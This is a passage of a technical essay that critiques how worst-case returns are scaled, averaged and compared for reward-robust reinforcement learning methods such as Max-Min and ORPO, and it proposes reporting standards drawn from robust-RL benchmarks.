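because a lower value would by itself give the reward a standard deviation above 1. With four equally common pairs, no policy can score below −1.73. With 10,000 equally common pairs, a policy could score close to −100. A score of −1.5 is therefore nearly the worst possible in the first environment and very mild in the second.

Finally, the scores leave out unseen pairs, and which pairs are unseen depends on the sample. If the reference policy visits a pair in one run out of 100, a sample of 20 runs misses it 82% of the time, and one of 200 runs misses it 13% of the time. The test for unseen pairs also differs between tomato watering and the continuous simulators, so the reported shares of time spent in unseen pairs aren't directly comparable either.

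### When one environment determines the mean

Max-Min's mean worst-case return over the five environments is about −67. Traffic accounts for 80% of this and the pandemic simulator for 19%. If the scores in the other three environments all rose to zero, the mean would change by less than 1%.

ORPO's mean is about −1.07 million, and more than 99% of it comes from the pandemic simulator. Comparing the two means is mostly comparing Max-Min in traffic with ORPO in the pandemic simulator. Max-Min has the better mean, but the size of the difference is almost meaningless.

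True returns have the same problem, but the dominant environment is glucose. The published normalized true returns in glucose are 6,000 for ORPO and 6,300 for Max-Min, while no other true return in the comparison exceeds 17. Glucose therefore supplies over 99% of each method's mean, which is about 1,206 for ORPO and 1,265 for Max-Min.

The glucose figures are probably too large by a factor of 1,000. The column heading gives both the raw and the normalized true returns in thousands, but the factor may apply only to the raw returns. If the normalized returns are 6.0 and 6.3, ORPO's mean becomes 7.3 and Max-Min's becomes 6.0. Which method has the higher mean true return therefore depends on how the heading is read.

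### Whether the published columns share a scale

Liu and colleagues publish both raw and normalized returns, so we can work out the divisor they used. In traffic, for example, Max-Min's raw true return is 254.01 above the reference policy's and its normalized return is 12.70, so the divisor is 20.

The table also gives an upper limit on each Max-Min policy's true return. This limit is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, or $\sqrt{p^2+s^2}$, where $p$ is the published proxy return and $s$ is calculated from $p$ and the worst-case return.

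| Environment | Divisor, true return | Divisor, proxy return | Max-Min's normalized true return | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 20 | 20 | 12.70 | 282 |
| Pandemic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 90 |
| Glucose | 5 | 0.5 | 6,300 | 239 |
| Tomato watering | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.56 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot | 0.065 | 0.095 | 5.38 | 0.97 |

The glucose and chatbot returns exceed their limits, so the columns can't all be accurate and on the same scale. A missing factor of 1,000 would explain the glucose return. The chatbot's divisor of 0.065 is suspicious because it would be a very small standard deviation for single answers. In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, average scores under the same large reward model ranged from 9.16 to 16.94. The divisor looks more like the variation of an average over many answers.

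The proxy divisors are also larger than the standard deviations used for ORPO's penalties, by factors ranging from 8 in tomato watering to 100,000 in traffic. If the worst-case returns use those standard deviations, no single correction would put all the columns on one scale.

One figure is also inconsistent with the rest of its column. In the pandemic simulator, Linear Max-Min's raw true return of −9.90 should give a normalized return of 2.64, but the published value is 3.65. The two would agree if −9.90 were a misprint for −9.09. Linear Max-Min has the highest true return in that environment with either value.

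### Wins and break-even correlations

Scale errors matter less if we compare methods only within each environment. Max-Min has a better worst-case return than ORPO in all five environments. It also does better than ORPO*, the version with a more thoroughly trained classifier, in three out of four. If Max-Min and ORPO were equally good, Max-Min would win all five comparisons by chance about 3% of the time.

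Counting wins ignores their size. Max-Min's lead of 0.14 in tomato watering counts as much as its lead of 5.3 million in the pandemic simulator. Liu and colleagues also chose Max-Min's $r$ mostly by worst-case return, which gave Max-Min an advantage in this comparison.

A designer who doesn't know $r$ can compare policies by plotting each one's worst-case return against $r$. If two policies' curves cross, one policy is safer with a weak proxy and the other with a strong one. Each curve depends only on $p$ and $s$, so readers can draw it if those two numbers are published.

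For a policy with a positive $p$, the curve also gives a score that doesn't depend on the researchers' choice of $r$. The worst-case return reaches zero at the *break-even correlation*

$$r_0 = \frac{s}{\sqrt{p^2+s^2}}$$

which is how closely the proxy must track the true reward before the policy is sure to match the reference policy. It lies between 0 and 1 in every environment, and lower is better.

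Calculated from the published proxy and worst-case returns, Max-Min's break-even correlation is about 0.49 for the chatbot, 0.90 for glucose, and 0.9999 for traffic and the pandemic simulator. ORPO needs a higher correlation in all four environments. The traffic policy is certified only if the proxy is almost perfect, which is easier to interpret than a score of −268.

Tomato watering shows how much these results depend on a consistent scale. The published $p$ gives a break-even correlation of 0.60 for Max-Min and 0.56 for ORPO. But the curve that fits the Max-Min policy's scores at four values of $r$ reaches zero at about $r = 0.91$.

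Liu and colleagues published such scores for three other Max-Min policies in tomato watering, so we can compare break-even correlations without relying on the published proxy returns.

| $r$ in training | Worst-case return at $r = 0.4$ | Break-even correlation | Raw true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.12 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | −1.37 | 0.91 | 8.24 |
| 0.7 | −1.82 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | −8.92 | None | 0.37 |

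The fitted curve for the last policy implies a negative $p$, so no correlation below 1 certifies it. The only successful policy ranks first by break-even correlation but second by its score at $r = 0.4$. Four policies are too few to show that this holds in general, but the difference suggests that comparing policies at a single $r$ can hide useful information.

### Medians and performance profiles

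In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend several alternatives to the mean for comparing algorithms over many tasks. One is the *interquartile mean*, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, pooled across all tasks and training runs. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and uses more of the data than the median.

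With only five environments, neither the median nor the interquartile mean solves the problem of comparing scores across them. Max-Min's median worst-case return is −1.71 and ORPO's is −27.54. Both are the glucose scores, so the median describes a single environment, and the ratio between the two medians depends on the choice of $r = 0.9$.

The interquartile mean can still depend mostly on one environment, because dropping a quarter of the scores removes one extreme environment but leaves the next most extreme. Liu and colleagues don't publish each seed's score, but we can approximate this mean by assuming that all five seeds in an environment scored its average. Max-Min's interquartile mean is then about −21, with about 95% of it from the pandemic simulator, and ORPO's is about −6,000, nearly all from traffic.

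A *performance profile* works better here. It gives the share of runs that score above each threshold, and we can again approximate it by treating each environment as one result.

| Threshold | Max-Min | ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| −1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| −2 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| −100 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| −1,000 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Max-Min's profile is at least as high as ORPO's at every threshold, including those between the rows. An extreme score can't outweigh the others, because missing a threshold by a million counts the same as missing it by one. But using the profile requires assuming that a given threshold means the same thing in every environment, so differences in $r$ and in coverage still affect it.

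### What five seeds can support

Five seeds are enough to confirm a large, consistent difference. If scores are roughly normal, a 95% confidence interval for the mean of five extends about 1.24 standard deviations on either side. In tomato watering, Max-Min has a higher worst-case return than ORPO, and the interval for the difference, based on the reported variation, is about 0.03 to 0.25. In the pandemic simulator, Max-Min leads ORPO* by 0.07 in true return, but the interval is −0.2 to 0.34, so the data don't show which is better.

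Agarwal and colleagues recommend *stratified bootstrap* intervals for summaries over several tasks. The researcher repeatedly resamples the runs within each task, with replacement, and recalculates the summary each time. The spread of the results indicates the uncertainty. But a failure that didn't occur in the original runs can't appear in a resample. If each training run has a 20% chance of failing, a set of five runs will contain no failures about a third of the time.

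The reported variation may also be too small. Liu and colleagues trained ORPO in the traffic environment with two penalty strengths that differ by about 2%. The raw true returns were −1,064 and −776, each with a reported standard deviation of about 1. Either such a small change in the penalty has a large effect, or training varies much more than the reported standard deviations indicate.

In traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 4% of ORPO's median return, compared with 0.4% of the mean in the main comparison by Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' settings also list only one random seed, 0, although the text describes five. This may be because their reported figures measure variation between test runs of the same trained policy. If so, intervals based on those figures, including the ones above, would be too narrow.

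Running more seeds also can't make up for having few environments. Running a hundred seeds would give a very precise estimate of the traffic score, but it wouldn't show how Max-Min performs in a sixth environment.

### Worst and average scores in robust benchmarks

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning have for years compared worst-case and average scores across several environments, though they usually vary the physics and keep the reward fixed. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from simulated robots whose masses and friction can change. They trained five algorithms on five robots, with ten seeds each, and tested every policy on a grid of physical settings. The worst-case score is the lowest on the grid, and the average score is the mean over the grid.

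To combine robots, they use two fixed points instead of a zero and a standard deviation. TD3, a standard algorithm trained in the normal environment, gets 0. M2TD3, which trains against an opponent that picks the physical settings, gets 1. A score $v$ becomes

$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}|}$$

| Training method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TD3: normal environment only | 0 | 0 |
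| M2TD3: opponent picks the physics | 1 | 1 |
| Domain randomization: physics drawn at random | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL: opponent applies forces | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP: opponent disturbs actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomization, which trains for average return, has the highest average return, and M2TD3 has the best worst-case return overall. RARL does better than ordinary training in the worst case but worse on average. Reporting only one measure would hide these differences, which is a good reason to publish both.

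The two columns aren't in the same units, because TD3 and M2TD3 define a separate scale for each, so subtracting 0.52 from 1.68 doesn't show how much domain randomization loses in the worst case. Normalization also becomes unreliable when the two fixed points are close together relative to the noise. For a humanoid robot learning to stand up, the normalized worst-case score has a reported variation of 3.32 for M2TD3 and 4.1 for domain randomization, both more than three times the gap of 1 between the fixed points. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that variation of this size prevents firm conclusions in many of their environments.

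A similar scale would suit worst-case returns over rewards, with the reference policy at 0 and the best achievable worst-case return at 1. In the earlier example with four state-action pairs, the best achievable worst-case return is 0.60, so policy D's 0.42 becomes 0.70 on this scale. For the general family of rewards, the published results don't allow this calculation, because no trained policy scored above zero and nobody knows the best achievable score.

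Linear Max-Min scored above zero over the narrower linear family built from the proxy's features, so we can provisionally set its score to 1 when comparing environments.

| Method | Traffic, published | Traffic, rescaled | Pandemic, published | Pandemic, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −3.5 | −2.41 | −3.7 |
| ORPO* | −0.44 | −2.2 | −1.36 | −2.1 |
| Max-Min | −0.06 | −0.3 | −1.11 | −1.7 |
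| Linear Max-Min | 0.20 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |

ORPO's published score is more than three times as low in the pandemic simulator as in traffic, but relative to Linear Max-Min, it did about equally badly in both. These relative scores would change if someone trained a better policy, and Linear Max-Min's own score is 1 by definition.

Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of change, including changes to rewards. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) can disturb observations, actions, reward signals and the environment's dynamics. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 algorithms under 273 settings, which also cover delays and changes in a task's appearance.

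Designers of robust algorithms still rarely focus on rewards. Chen and colleagues list the kind of change that each robust method is meant to handle. Nine entries are for dynamics, four for observations and two for changes in a task's meaning or appearance, but none for rewards. They also found that the kind of change a method is designed for doesn't reliably predict where it does well. A method designed for uncertain rewards therefore needs to be tested on them, and disturbing the reward signal is only a partial substitute for testing on a family of possible true rewards.

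### What a comparable score requires

For readers to compare worst-case returns between environments or papers, a publication should give:

- the family of rewards, the value of $r$, and how the researchers chose it
- $p$ and $s$ for every policy, so that readers can recalculate the score at any other $r$
- the mean and standard deviation used to normalize each reward, and whether they refer to single steps or whole runs
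- how the reference policy was made, and the share of time it spends in unseen pairs when tested on a second sample of its own runs
- each trained policy's share of time in unseen pairs, with the test for "unseen" and the number of runs behind it
- raw and normalized returns for each environment, with worst-case and average scores side by side
- the score of every training seed, from new runs made after choosing the settings
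- the best worst-case return that anyone has achieved in that environment over the same family
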